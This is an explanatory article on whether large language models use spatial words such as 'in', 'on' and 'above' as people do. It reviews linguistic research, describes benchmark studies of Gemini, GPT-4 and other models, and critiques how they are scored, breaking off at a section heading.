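# Do large language models understand spatial language as people do?

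## What is spatial language, and what would count as understanding it?

Spatial language is the part of a language that people use to say where things are. A speaker who says "The cup is on the table" locates one thing, the cup, by relating it to another, the table, which the listener can easily find. The cup is the located object and the table is the reference object. Linguists, including Levinson and Wilkins (2006) in *The background to the study of the language of space*, often call them figure and ground.

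The located object and the reference object are not interchangeable, even when swapping them would describe the same arrangement. People looking from the square say that the bicycle is in front of the cathedral, not that the cathedral is behind the bicycle. Schwertfeger (2005), in *Fine-grained Qualitative Spatial Reasoning about Point Positions*, explains this choice by a preference for large, conspicuous reference objects.

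Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely produce sentences like these, mostly without noticeable errors. It is harder to determine whether the models understand them, partly because "understand" covers several abilities that need different tests.

### Contact, direction and distance

"On", "in", "touching" and "outside" express topological relations of contact, overlap, containment and separation, which don't change when space is stretched or bent. If a dot is inside a ring on a rubber sheet, it stays inside however hard someone pulls the sheet. Levinson and Wilkins concede that the term "topological" fits ordinary words only loosely. It reached linguistics through Jean Piaget's work on children, and some of the relations it covers aren't topological in the mathematical sense. For example, a cup on a table is supported by the table, and support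 depends on forces. Logicians have a stricter version, a calculus called RCC-8 with eight relations between regions.

Directional relations, such as "left of", "above" and "north of", specify which way one thing lies from another. Qualitative distance relations, such as "near" and "far", describe how far apart things are without giving a number. Levinson and Wilkins group nearness with contact and containment because none of these requires an angle. *SpaRC and SpaRP* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024), a set of test questions for language models, lists distance as a separate family. That division is more useful here because stretching a surface can change whether two things on it are near each other, but not whether one touches or contains the other.

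Distance words are also the vaguest of these terms. Schwertfeger notes that what counts as far depends on whether the speaker has a desk, a home or a city in mind. Even when two places are both far from a third, we can infer very little about the distance between them. If the bakery and the church are both far from the school, they may be neighbours or at opposite ends of town.

### Where is the front of a parked car?

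A directional word needs a frame of reference to fix the direction. *Can language restructure cognition?* (Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, 2004) defines a frame of reference as a coordinate system for working out and stating where objects are with respect to other objects. *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (Levinson, 1996) distinguishes three, and the example of a ball beside a parked car shows how they differ.

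Suppose a car points east, and a woman standing on the pavement south of it, facing its side, is told that the ball is in front of the car. She may take this to mean that the ball is by the front bumper. This interpretation uses the intrinsic frame, which relies on the car having a front of its own. English assigns fronts by function. A car's front is the end that normally leads when it moves, and a television's front is the side that people watch. She may instead use the relative frame, which depends on where she stands, and take the ball to be between her and the car. The absolute frame uses fixed bearings. English "in front of" has no absolute reading, so a speaker using that frame would say that the ball by the bumper is east of the car.

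Moving things about shows what each description depends on.

| Frame | Sentence | Where the ball lies | Change that makes the sentence false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | "in front of the car" | by the front bumper | the car turns round on the spot |
| Relative | "in front of the car" | between the woman and the car | the woman crosses to the other side |
| Absolute | "east of the car" | by the front bumper | woman, car and ball all swing round together by a quarter turn |

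Which conclusions are valid also depends on the frame. An intrinsic relation holds between two things, whereas a relative one involves three, including the viewer. If the woman sees the ball to the left of the car and the car to the left of a van, then from where she stands the ball is also left of the van, and the van is right of the car. Compass directions allow the same two kinds of inference, but intrinsic fronts allow neither, as Levinson points out. A taxi may be in front of a bus, by the bus's own front, but the bus is not behind the taxi if the taxi is facing it.

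Speakers who use the relative frame also differ in how they assign a front to an object that has none, such as a tree. Most English speakers treat the tree as if it faced them, so the near side is its front. Speakers of Hausa, a West African language, treat it as facing the same way they do, so a ball on the near side is "behind" the tree. Speakers of the same language don't always use the same reading. In *Turn around to have a look?*, Beller, Singmann and colleagues (2015) showed people sketches of an observer and two objects and offered eight answers, from "in front of" to "behind and to the right of". For objects without a front, Americans used the facing-me reading about 64% of the time and the facing-away reading about 25%. For Germans, the figures were 80% and 9%. The facing-away reading was more common among Mandarin speakers, who used it 42% of the time and the facing-me reading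 21%, and among speakers of Tongan, a Polynesian language, who used them 55% and 12% of the time. The percentages don't add up to 100 because they count only the sketches in which the answer showed which reading the person was using.

Some languages describe location without referring to the viewer at all. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr in Australia use fixed bearings even for the body, and would warn someone of an ant on their south leg, as Majid and colleagues report. In Tenejapa, in southern Mexico, speakers of the Mayan language Tzeltal ask for the "uphill" cup on a table, where uphill means roughly south. Levinson had Tzeltal and Dutch speakers memorise a row of toy animals, turn round, and rebuild the row on another table. On at least four of five trials, 95% of the Dutch speakers kept the animals heading to the same side of their own bodies, while 75% of the Tzeltal speakers kept them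 heading in the same compass direction. Researchers who compare a model's answers with people's therefore need to specify which group of people they mean.

### Fitting words, valid inferences, human answers

One test can measure whether a model picks a word that fits a scene. Another can measure whether the model draws valid inferences from spatial statements, such as concluding from "the ring is in the box" and "the box is in the drawer" that the ring is in the drawer. A third can measure whether the model answers as human speakers do, including where they hesitate, disagree or make mistakes. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

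If a spoon is apart from a cup, and the cup is apart from a plate, the spoon and plate could be in any spatial relation, including touching. People asked to name a single relation still tend to say that they are apart. Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?*, describe an experiment of this kind that Ragni and colleagues published in 2007, with 20 German and 20 Mongolian speakers. Both groups chose separation whenever the premises allowed it. Across the questions, between 30% and 87.5% of people agreed on the most common answer, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choice among eight relations. Since all eight relations are possible in the spoon example, someone could reason correctly about it and still not give the most common answer.

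Two models can also match human preferences about equally often but differ greatly in logical accuracy. When Cohn and Blackwell put such questions to language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human favourite on 18 of 37 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 21. But GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a relation that the premises rule out 17 times, and Claude only twice. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the scores don't describe current systems, though they still show why agreement with people shouldn't be the only measure.

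A word can fit a scene without being the one a speaker would choose. In *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets*, Li, Carstensen and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label 71 pictures in Spanish. It labeled 41 of them *en*, which covers "in", "on" and "at". *En* is correct for a cup on a table, but Spanish speakers often preferred the more specific *sobre*.

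Some researchers set a stricter standard for understanding. *SpatialText*, a 2026 benchmark, starts from a theory in cognitive psychology that a reader who understands a description builds a mental layout that does not depend on one viewpoint. It reports that models rely on common associations instead, and concludes that they build no verifiable layout. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from wrong answers alone. Such errors show that a model does not reliably use a layout, but it could still have a patchy one.

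### When is an answer right?

Measuring accuracy requires a right answer, and in spatial language the right answer usually depends on assumptions. Rizvi and colleagues give an example in which A is left of B, B is above C, and the question is where A is relative to C. In StepGame, a well-known set of test questions, the answer is "above and to the left", because objects are points and each statement is taken as complete, so "left" means exactly left, at the same height. In SpartUN, another set, objects have a size and statements are taken as partial. A may then be left of B and also far below it, perhaps lower than C, so no direction follows. Both answers are correct under their own assumptions. A model that has learned one convention will fail a test that uses the other, even if it understands "left".

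To judge how human-like a model's answers are, we need to know how many speakers gave each answer. Li and colleagues show how much this matters by scoring the same labels in two ways. Their binary score gives a label full marks if at least one speaker used it, and Gemini averaged 0.91 across seven languages. Their graded score is the share of speakers who used the label, and Gemini averaged 0.48. Part of the drop occurs because speakers disagree, and where they do, even the most popular label scores well under 1. For English, Chinese, French and Japanese, Gemini came within 0.15 of the highest graded score that any set of labels could get.

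A raw agreement score therefore means little without the guess rate, which is the score random answers would get, and the human ceiling, which is the agreement one speaker reaches with other speakers. A model that answers like a speaker cannot be expected to score above that ceiling.

A simplified version of the American figures for "in front of" can serve as a worked example. Suppose a ball lies between a viewer and a tree, and of 100 speakers, 64 choose "in front of", 25 choose "behind", and the other 11 are spread evenly over the remaining six options.

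- Random answers match a given speaker one time in eight, so the guess rate is 12.5%.
- Two speakers picked at random agree if both say "in front of" (0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41) or both say "behind" (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06), and hardly ever otherwise. The human ceiling is about 47%.
- A model that agrees with speakers 40% of the time looks poor next to 100%. On the scale from guess rate to ceiling it has covered (40 − 12.5) ÷ (47 − 12.5), or about 80% of the distance.

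An average agreement score rewards a model for siding with the majority rather than for varying as people do. A model that always answers "in front of" agrees with 64% of speakers and so beats the ceiling, while one that reproduces the human distribution exactly, including "behind" a quarter of the time, scores only 47%. To test whether a model varies as people do, a tester has to collect many answers from it and compare their full distribution with the human one.

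Guess rates can also mislead, because they are not always one divided by the number of options. In one of Cohn and Blackwell's tasks, the model had to list every relation the premises allow, with partial credit for a partly correct list. Random lists scored 0.31, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.33 was barely above chance. When the task was to name the relation people favour, random guessing scored 0.13 and the same model scored 0.44, more than three times chance.

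Model scores can mislead without a human score for comparison. For *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) described household scenes in words and asked 13 models about them. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89% of the simple stated facts right, but only about 23% of the questions that involve a change of viewpoint. Native speakers who took a pilot version, also from text alone, scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the limits of working memory. They may be right, though a score of zero in every language could also reflect a problem with the items or the scoring. Either way, the models' low scores do not show that they fall short of people.

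### What a model has to go on

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. They then train it on examples of good answers so that it follows instructions. Many current models also train on images. From text alone, a model can learn only which words "on" appears with, including "cup" and "table" but also "Monday" and "diet". Philosophers and computer scientists still dispute whether that is enough to learn what the word means.

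A reasoning model is further trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) prints the steps Gemini 3 Flash wrote for a problem about how several views of a scene fit together. The model provisionally labels the first view north and starts placing the other three around it. It then writes that a silver sedan appears in more than one view, and that these could be several cars or a single space seen from a turning viewpoint. A person with pencil and paper might work through the problem in much the same way.

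Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps helps less. On Pan and colleagues' viewpoint questions, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 32 percentage points but lowered the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's by 16.

Writing out steps should help a model most with inference, because it breaks a long problem into short ones. It is less clear why it would bring the model closer to human preferences. People don't work out in stages that a cup is "on" a table, and a model that works through every arrangement the premises allow may end up further from the answer most people would give.

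## Do models use "in", "on" and similar words as speakers do?

Linguists usually study which spatial words people choose by showing them pictures and asking questions such as "Where is the cup?" The most widely used set, Bowerman and Pederson's *Topological relations picture series* (1992), has 71 line drawings, including a cup on a table, a ring on a finger, a fish in a bowl and a spider on a ceiling. An arrow or a colour marks the object to be located. Bowerman designed the task for young children, and she and Pederson later developed it for comparing languages.

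The instructions for interviewers rule out some natural replies. For a picture of a shoe on a foot, interviewers should accept "It is on her foot" but not "Someone is wearing it". For the spider, they want "on the ceiling" rather than "in the house". They also try to learn which descriptions speakers would reject. In English, for example, raindrops can be "on" a window but not "on top of" it. The answers therefore show how people describe a location when asked, which may differ from how they would describe the scene unprompted.

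### How languages divide the drawings

English "on" covers the cup, the ring and the spider, although the cup rests on its support, the ring encircles it and the spider clings to its underside. In *'Natural concepts' in the spatial topological domain*, Levinson and Meira (2003) tested whether every language has one word centred on containment and another centred on support, with differences only at the edges. They studied nine unrelated languages, including Basque, Lao and Tiriyó, which is spoken in Brazil and Surinam, and recorded which drawings most speakers of each language described with the same preposition or equivalent word. When they compared the groupings in four languages, no two drawings in the "in" and "on" areas were grouped together in all four. The only three drawings grouped together in all four were "under" scenes.

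Some of the words have no English counterpart. Tiriyó has one for being in water and another for hanging down on both sides of a support. Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, has one that means roughly "attached by spiking". The sample was small, with a single speaker for one language. The comparison also left out verbs, which carry much of the spatial information in some languages. Even so, a few counterexamples are enough to refute a claim about every language.

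The differences follow a pattern. According to Levinson and Meira, Bowerman and Pederson studied some forty languages and found that many of the drawings form a scale from full containment to resting on top. If a language uses the same "on" word for a cup on a table and a ring on a finger, it also uses that word for a picture on a wall, which falls between them on the scale.

People also largely agree on the clearest cases. Carstensen, Kachergis and colleagues (2019), in *“Natural concepts” revisited in the spatial-topological domain*, asked 139 speakers of seven languages to complete a sentence for each drawing and then choose the best example of each word they had used. For 76 of the 85 main words, speakers of the same language agreed on the best example more than chance would predict. A rabbit in a cage and a pencil on a desk were among the nine drawings that many people picked as best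 examples in all seven languages.

### Why a bowl differs from a plate

Even within English, geometry alone does not determine which word speakers use. The linguist Annette Herskovits proposed in 1986 that "in" means, roughly, that the reference object includes the located object. But Feist and Gentner (2012) point out that an apple on top of a heap of fruit is "in the bowl" even if it sits above the rim, while a pear under an upturned bowl is not, although the bowl surrounds it.

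One explanation is that "in" and "on" also express control, in the sense that if someone moves the bowl, the apple moves with it. *In and on* (Garrod, Ferrier and Campbell, 1999) tested this with videos of a ping-pong ball at five heights in and above a glass bowl. In some videos other balls held it up, and in some a wire ran from it to a stand. 53 students rated "The ball is in the bowl" from 1 to 5, and another 67 judged whether the ball would keep its place relative to the bowl if the bowl moved sideways. Across the 20 scenes, the two sets of judgements correlated at 0.83.

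Control mattered mainly where the geometry was unclear. When the ball was below the rim, the average rating was above 4.5, and neither the wire nor the other balls made a difference. When the ball was level with the rim or higher, supporting balls made people more willing to say "in", and a wire could make them less willing. Garrod and colleagues found something similar for "on". They used a heavy weight that always rested on a plank, with a string or chain above it that was detached, loose or tight. The tighter the connection, the less confident people were that the weight was "on the plank". Their confidence had a correlation of 0.98 with other people's judgements of what would happen if the plank were removed, though this was based on only six scenes.

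What an object is for also affects whether people choose "in" or "on". Feist and Gentner showed 91 students the same pictures of a coin or a firefly in the middle of a tray, but called the tray by a different name for each group. The students chose "in" over "on" 65% of the time when the tray was called a "bowl", 50% when it was a "dish" and 9% when it was a "plate". Across all the scenes, they also chose "in" more often as the surface became more curved, from 38% for nearly flat surfaces to 54% for deeply curved ones. Coventry's *Function, geometry and spatial prepositions* reports three more experiments in which a functional context made people more likely to use "in" for an object that the reference object did not enclose.

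"In" and "on" also cover several kinds of containment and support. In *Containment and Support* (2017), Landau, Johannes and colleagues argue that these subtypes affect how people use the words across languages and how children learn them. In *Evidence for a Core Representation for Support in Early Language Development* (2020), Lakusta, Brucato and Landau describe how English speakers tend to use prepositions for some kinds of support and verbs for others. Adults tend to say that a cup "is on" a table, but they often use verbs such as "stick" and "hang" for a stamp on an envelope or a coat on a hook.

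A model that only reads text cannot see how curved the tray is, but it does see the noun used for it. "Bowl" and "plate" convey much of the information English speakers use to choose between "in" and "on", and a model can learn from text that "in the bowl" and "on the plate" are common phrases.

### Gemini 3 Flash and the 71 drawings

Li and colleagues showed the drawings to a model in much the way linguists show them to people. They gave Gemini 3 Flash a file with the 71 drawings and 149 newer scenes, each page naming the located object and the reference object, and asked for one spatial term per scene in each of 23 languages. They chose Gemini after trying several models and prompts, so the results don't represent a typical model.

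For seven of the languages, Li and colleagues could compare the labels with those that Carstensen and colleagues collected from 13 to 29 speakers per language. A word that only one of 18 speakers chose gets a binary score of 1 but a graded score of 0.06.

Gemini's binary score was above 0.9 in every language except Korean. For 15 of the 71 drawings, it gave the bare Korean ending *-e*, roughly "at", which no speaker had used on its own. Korean speakers often chose verbs instead, such as *kkiwojyeo* ("fitted on") for the ring and *geollyeo* ("hanging") for a telephone on a wall. Choi, McDonough and colleagues (1999) note in *Early Sensitivity to Language-Specific Spatial Categories in English and Korean* that the two languages sort such scenes very differently. The prompt may also partly explain Gemini's answers, because it asked for "a single spatial term", whereas the Korean speakers filled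 a gap in an everyday sentence, which leaves more room for a verb.

Gemini's trouble in Spanish was that it often gave the catch-all *en* where people preferred a more specific word, such as *adentro* ("inside") for a fish in a bowl. Levinson and Meira found a similar pair of words in Tiriyó. For two drawings, nearly all the speakers offered a specific word for being on a summit, but when asked, they all accepted the broader word for "on top of" as well. If *en* works the same way, many of Gemini's Spanish labels are acceptable but not what a speaker would say first, which is what the graded score measures. The variety of human answers may not explain the problem. Carstensen and colleagues collected 146 different labels in Spanish and 149 in Korean, against 22 in French, but Mandarin speakers produced 100, and Gemini came close to the best possible graded score in Mandarin.

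Li and colleagues also used an older collection with one speaker for each of 21 languages. Gemini matched the speaker on more than 80% of the drawings in 12 of the languages. Agreement was lowest for French and Hindi, but the French speaker may have been unusual. This person described a stamp as "on the top right of" a letter, not "on" it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the graded scores. A graded score is the chance of matching a speaker picked at random, so it should be close to the rate of matching a single speaker. Yet Gemini's average graded score was 0.48, while its average rate of matching a single speaker was 0.80. The two collections cover different sets of languages but have five in common, so the languages probably don't explain the whole gap. The researchers may also have recorded answers in different detail, and a model is less likely to match a speaker when a collection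 keeps every distinct phrase. I would therefore be wary of treating either number as Gemini's overall rate of matching speakers.

### The same scores without the pictures

Li and colleagues then removed the drawings from the file and left only the names of the objects. The scores barely moved.

| Human labels | Score | With drawings | Without drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 languages, 13 to 29 speakers each | Binary | 0.91 | 0.90 |
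| 7 languages, 13 to 29 speakers each | Graded | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 21 languages, one speaker each | Match | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The researchers conclude that image analysis contributes little, if anything, to the scores. That seems right, so the test provides almost no evidence of whether Gemini can see that one thing is on another. For example, the words "cup" and "table" already suggest "on", because a cup is seldom under or beside a table.

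But besides the names, every prompt gave Gemini a label for each scene in a reference language, which was English for all the target languages except English itself. For the 71 drawings, these labels were the most common answers from Carstensen and colleagues' English speakers. So when Gemini labelled the cup in Spanish, the prompt already included the English answer, "on". The prompt instructed Gemini not to translate, but the results don't show whether it translated anyway. Translation is a workable way to produce such labels. A 2023 project by Meewis, Fourtassi and Dautriche, which Li and colleagues mention, compiled labels for the same drawings in 73 languages by machine-translating English descriptions.

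The English score has a separate problem, because it partly measures how well words are preserved when they go from English into Chinese and back. The prompt for English listed Chinese labels that Gemini had produced earlier, after being shown the English speakers' answers. Li and colleagues then scored the new English labels against those same speakers' answers.

Gemini probably did not get this far by swapping each English word for a fixed equivalent. Dutch speakers use *op* for a plaster on a leg and *aan* for a picture on a wall, both "on" in English, and Gemini's binary score in Dutch was still above 0.9, so it must have used the objects as well as the English word. However, the binary score is lenient, and on the graded score Gemini's Dutch and Spanish results fell further short of the maximum. My best guess is that Gemini knows a lot about which word goes with which pair of objects,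 and that the English labels helped by an unknown amount. Models may well be able to learn this kind of usage from text, whether or not they understand space.

A cleaner test would leave out the reference labels and use scenes in which the objects' names mislead. Li and colleagues have already drawn some, such as a fish outside its bowl, among 42 new scenes that ten Chinese and seven English speakers labelled. Given only "fish" and "fishbowl", a model would presumably answer "in". If it answered "outside" when also given the picture, but no label, it would be using information from the picture.

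Li and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They grant that the English labels introduce a bias, and say they care less about how the model reaches its answers than about whether the answers are reliable. They want to use a model's labels to decide which scenes and languages people should label next, not to replace human participants. For that purpose, the model only has to be roughly right about how languages differ, and Gemini was moderately accurate. For each of 16 languages, they measured the distance to the nearest of Carstensen and colleagues' seven languages, once using Gemini's labels and once using people's. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.49, with a wide margin of error (0.19 to 0.83).

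They also expect the method to work only for languages with plenty of written text, and take the 249 languages in Google Translate as an upper limit. Four of the nine languages in Levinson and Meira's comparison are not among those 249, so the method is least usable for some of the languages that showed how much "in" and "on" can vary.

### Would a model notice the wire?

The 71 drawings can't show whether an object's function affects a model's choice of preposition as it does people's, because each object keeps the same name and shape throughout. A tester could easily adapt Feist and Gentner's experiment by describing a shallow tray with a coin in the middle, changing only the noun for the tray, and comparing the model's share of "in" answers with the experiment's 65% for a bowl and 9% for a plate. But a model could pass that test just by choosing the preposition that usually goes with each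 noun.

The ping-pong balls would make a harder test. "Ball" and "bowl" stay the same in every scene, so common phrases would be of little help. The scenes differ in whether a wire or a pile of other balls holds the ball in place. If a model became less likely to use "in" when a wire held the ball above the rim, but not when the ball lay at the bottom, it would be responding as the Glasgow students did.

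### Are the same uses of a preposition similar to a model and to people?

Another approach is to ask which uses of a preposition belong together rather than which word fits. In *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Taroni, Moncla and Laforest (2026) printed cards with 30 sentences from Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days*, each containing a French spatial preposition. They asked 35 colleagues, all native French speakers, to sort the cards into piles by the similarity of the spatial relations. They measured the similarity of two sentences by the share of people who put them in the same pile.

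The model tested was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from 2020 that turns text into lists of numbers and is not a chatbot. Each preposition, as used in its sentence, was represented by a list of 4,096 numbers. The sentence pairs were then ranked by cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two such lists point in the same direction. This ranking was almost unrelated to the human one, with a correlation of 0.079.

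Taroni and colleagues then trained a small extra step on the human judgements. It multiplies each list by a matrix *P* that boils the 4,096 numbers down to five, and predicts the similarity of sentences *i* and *j* from what is left:

similarity(*i*, *j*) = (*P* *f*ᵢ) · (*P* *f*ⱼ)

Here *f*ᵢ and *f*ⱼ are the original lists, and the dot means multiplying the five pairs of numbers and adding up the results. The correlation with people rose to 0.78 on pairs held out of training. It was 0.26 with one number instead of five. With a hundred, it fell to 0.58, probably because the larger matrix fitted quirks of the training pairs.

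The model's numbers do contain information that matches people's sorting, but the raw comparison obscures it, and extracting it required human answers. The 0.78 also calls for some caution, because thirty sentences make only 435 pairs, and both sentences in a held-out pair may have appeared in other pairs during training. At least seven of the sentences contain *dans* ("in"), and Taroni and colleagues warn that people may have sorted partly by the word itself. If so, the matrix could do well just by identifying which preposition each sentence contains. The researchers call the sorting a pilot study and suggest controlling for shared words and comparing other source languages.

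### Building the scene from the words

Sim, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran an older experiment in the opposite direction, from word to scene, reported in *Evaluating the Generation of Spatial Relations in Text and Image Generative Models*. They gave five language models and three image generators instructions such as "a cube in front of a sphere", covering ten prepositions. The language models wrote out positions for the shapes, and a graphics program turned these into a picture. Ten online raters judged each picture. GPT-4 got 82.6% fully right. Even the weakest language model, Llama 2, got 58.0%, compared with 50.9% for the best image generator, DALL·E 3. Developers have since replaced all of these systems, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern of errors is still worth examining.

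The language models did worst with "on", averaging 51.3%, compared with 79.8% for "inside" and 84.5% for "above". Sim and colleagues attribute this to the precision that contact requires. If two cubes are each one unit high, the centre of the upper one must be exactly one unit above the centre of the lower one, or the cubes will either overlap or have a gap between them. A person putting a cup on a table doesn't need to be this precise, because gravity brings the cup into contact with the table. Many of the failures may therefore have been errors in arithmetic rather than in understanding "on".

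The errors with "inside" are harder to excuse. Mixtral, a smaller model that came second overall, got "inside" right in 82.5% of simple instructions but only 27.8% of those that included a second relation. Some of its cubes were larger than the cylinders meant to contain them.

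## Do models rate "above", "below", "left" and "right" as people do?

Angle matters most for "above", "below", "left" and "right", whereas an object's function matters a great deal for "in" and "on". A lamp directly over a table is a perfect example of "above". If the lamp hangs off to one side, "above" still applies, but it fits less well as the lamp's angle from the vertical grows.

Psychologists call the map of better and worse positions around a reference object a spatial template. In the usual version, the template for "above" has a good region straight up from the reference object, an acceptable region at angles up to 90 degrees, and a bad region everywhere else. Logan and Sadler developed the idea in a 1996 chapter and proposed that people judge a sentence in four steps, which Kluth, Burigo and Knoeferle summarise in *Modeling the Directionality of Attention During Spatial Language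 Comprehension*. On this account, people pick out the two objects, fix a frame of reference on the reference object, lay the word's template over it, and judge how well the located object's position fits. When Logan and Sadler asked people to guess an object's position from a description, people tended to choose a spot close to the reference object and in line with the ideal direction.

### Forty-eight positions

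In *Spatial language and spatial representation*, Hayward and Tarr (1995) used pictures to map the templates. The reference object sat in the middle of a 7 by 7 grid, and the located object appeared in each of the other 48 cells. In one experiment, people described the relation with a preposition of their choice. In another, they rated from 1 to 7 how well "above", "below", "left" and "right" applied. People used these words most often, and rated them highest, when the two objects lined up vertically or horizontally.

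Two more experiments tested memory and perception. When people had to click where the located object had been, their horizontal placement was most accurate if the object had been directly above or below the reference object, and their vertical placement was most accurate if it had been directly to one side. Describing the arrangement in words beforehand made no difference. People were also better at noticing that an object had moved if it started directly above, below or beside the reference object. Hayward and Tarr suggest that visual perception may determine how language divides up space.

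People in Hayward and Tarr's study rated "left" and "right" as applying about as well as "above" and "below". The first experiment had also seemed to show that people prefer vertical words, but Hayward and Tarr counted only the first preposition in each answer, so "above and to the left" was counted as vertical. Musca (2007), in a summary of the paper, concludes that this skewed the result. People may just tend to mention the vertical direction first.

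### Calculating a rating

Regier and Carlson (2001), in *Grounding Spatial Language in Perception*, turned the template into a formula, the attentional vector-sum model. It takes the shape of the reference object and the position of the located object, which it treats as a point, and calculates how acceptable "above" is:

1. Find the focus of attention, which is the point on top of the reference object that is directly below the located object, or as close to directly below as possible.
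2. Give each point *i* of the reference object a weight, *a*ᵢ = exp(−*d*ᵢ ÷ λσ). Here *d*ᵢ is its distance from the focus, σ is the distance from the focus to the located object, and λ is a number fitted to people's ratings.
3. Draw an arrow from each point to the located object, multiply it by the point's weight, and add up the arrows.
4. Measure the angle δ between the total and straight up, and convert it to a score, slope × δ + intercept.
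5. Multiply by a height factor, which is close to 1 well above the reference object and close to 0 well below its top.

In this worked example, a ball is above and to the right of a box. To keep the arithmetic short, three points 20 pixels apart represent the box, at the left end, middle and right end of its flat top. The ball is 30 pixels to the right of the right-hand end and 40 pixels higher. Kluth and colleagues (2016), in *Shifts of Attention During Spatial Language Comprehension*, fitted the model to Regier and Carlson's data and obtained λ = 0.189, a slope of −0.005 per degree and an intercept of 0.973.

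| Point on the box | Distance from focus | Weight | Arrow to the ball (right, up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right end (the focus) | 0 | 1 | 30, 40 |
| Middle | 20 | 0.12 | 50, 40 |
| Left end | 40 | 0.015 | 70, 40 |

The weighted arrows add up to one that goes about 37 right and 45 up, so it points 39 degrees from vertical. The angle score is therefore 0.973 − 0.005 × 39, or about 0.78.

For a flat-topped object, the height factor at height *h* above the top is the average of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.083*h*)) and 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*h*)). At 40 pixels the factor is 0.98, which lowers the result to 0.76, or 6.9 on the 0 to 9 scale that Regier and Carlson's participants used. A ball 40 pixels above the middle of the box would get 8.6. If the original ball dropped until it was level with the top of the box, its rating would fall to 2.4.

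Kluth and colleagues found that the model fits people's ratings well, with a typical error of 0.66 points across 337 positions around ten reference objects. They also built a version in which the arrows run from the located object to the reference object, because eye-tracking had shown that people can understand these sentences without shifting their gaze from the reference object to the located object. Its typical error was 0.70, too close to tell the two versions apart. So a good match to people's ratings doesn't show how people produce them.

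Neither version accounts for how objects are used. In a 1999 experiment that Kluth and colleagues describe, when people were asked to put a tube of toothpaste above a toothbrush, they placed it over the bristles rather than the middle of the brush.

Positions exactly on an axis also get higher ratings than they would if ratings fell linearly with the angle from the axis. *A Pragmatic Model of Spatial Language* (Vanooteghem and Schaeken, 2025) explains this by the other phrases a speaker could have used. If a snack is directly to the left of a bottle, "to the left" is the only direction term that fits. If the snack is a little higher, "above and to the left" also fits, so a listener has some reason to expect that phrase instead.

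They tested this on 20 English speakers using an invisible 7 by 7 grid. The bonus for being exactly on an axis appeared when there were only two objects. It disappeared when a third object stood right beside the reference object in the ideal direction. Their explanation predicts this, because a speaker could then have used the third object as the reference point. The evidence was moderate, and some participants did not show the pattern.

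### Five models and a grid of coordinates

In *Spatial Representation of Large Language Models in 2D Scene*, Wu and Deng (2025) adapted Hayward and Tarr's two language tasks for models that read only text. The prompt described a 7 by 7 grid with [1,1] at the bottom left and [7,7] at the top right. The reference object was at [4,4], and the located object was in one of the other 48 cells. In the naming task, the model had to supply suitable prepositions without using compass directions, a clock face or degrees. This task used five pairs of objects, such as a ring and a computer, and had 240 trials. In the rating task, the model rated statements containing "above", "below", "left" or "right" on a scale from 1 to 7. This task used two pairs of objects with the four words and had 384 trials.

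The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen-Turbo, Llama 3 8B and one from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Wu and Deng ran each at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They then compared the models' results with Hayward and Tarr's human data, using

difference = ‖*M* − *H*‖ ÷ max(‖*M*‖, ‖*H*‖)

*M* and *H* are grids of numbers for the model and for people, such as the share of answers in each cell that put a vertical word first. The double bars mean squaring every number in a grid, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Identical grids score 0. These are the naming results at temperature 0:

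| Model | Valid answers | Difference, vertical words | Difference, horizontal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91% | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Zhipu AI | 95% | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 72% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Two errors in the paper make these results easy to misread. The methods passage calls "above" and "below" horizontal and "left" and "right" vertical, while the results use the labels in the normal way. The text also says the table gives percentages of invalid answers, while the caption says valid. The caption must be right, because Wu and Deng name GPT-4 and the Zhipu model as the most reliable.

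Temperature made little difference overall, although the share of Qwen-Turbo's answers that were valid fell from 72% to 54% between the lowest and highest settings. Llama 3 8B's horizontal difference was exactly 1 at the middle setting and about 0.77 at the other two. A model that never put a horizontal word first would score exactly 1, so the score of 1 may be a processing error.

### The preference for vertical words

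Every model except Qwen-Turbo tended to put a vertical word first, and Wu and Deng conclude that models share this preference with people. They suggest that gravity makes vertical words more common in the human language that models learn from. But this result has the same problem as Hayward and Tarr's, because it counts only the first preposition. When Wu and Deng counted all the words in each answer, GPT-4 and the Zhipu model used both vertical and horizontal words in nearly every cell. The models may have picked up a habit of word order, which they could learn from text.

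The difference scores also make GPT-4 look more human for vertical words than it probably is. Suppose that in two cells people put a vertical word first 90% and 50% of the time, while a model does so 100% and 80%. The vertical difference is 0.25. If all the other answers start with a horizontal word, the horizontal shares are 10% and 50% for people and 0% and 20% for the model. The gap is the same size, but the formula divides it by a smaller number, so the difference is 0.62. GPT-4's scores of 0.33 and 0.79 could likewise both come from its putting vertical words first more often than people do. Wu and Deng say that it overemphasised the vertical.

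*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) also provides some evidence against a general vertical advantage inside models. It describes an attempt to change the answers of two models that process images by altering their internal activations. The effect was larger in Qwen-7B, where the change was 0.22 for left and right but only 0.07 for above and below.

### Flat ratings

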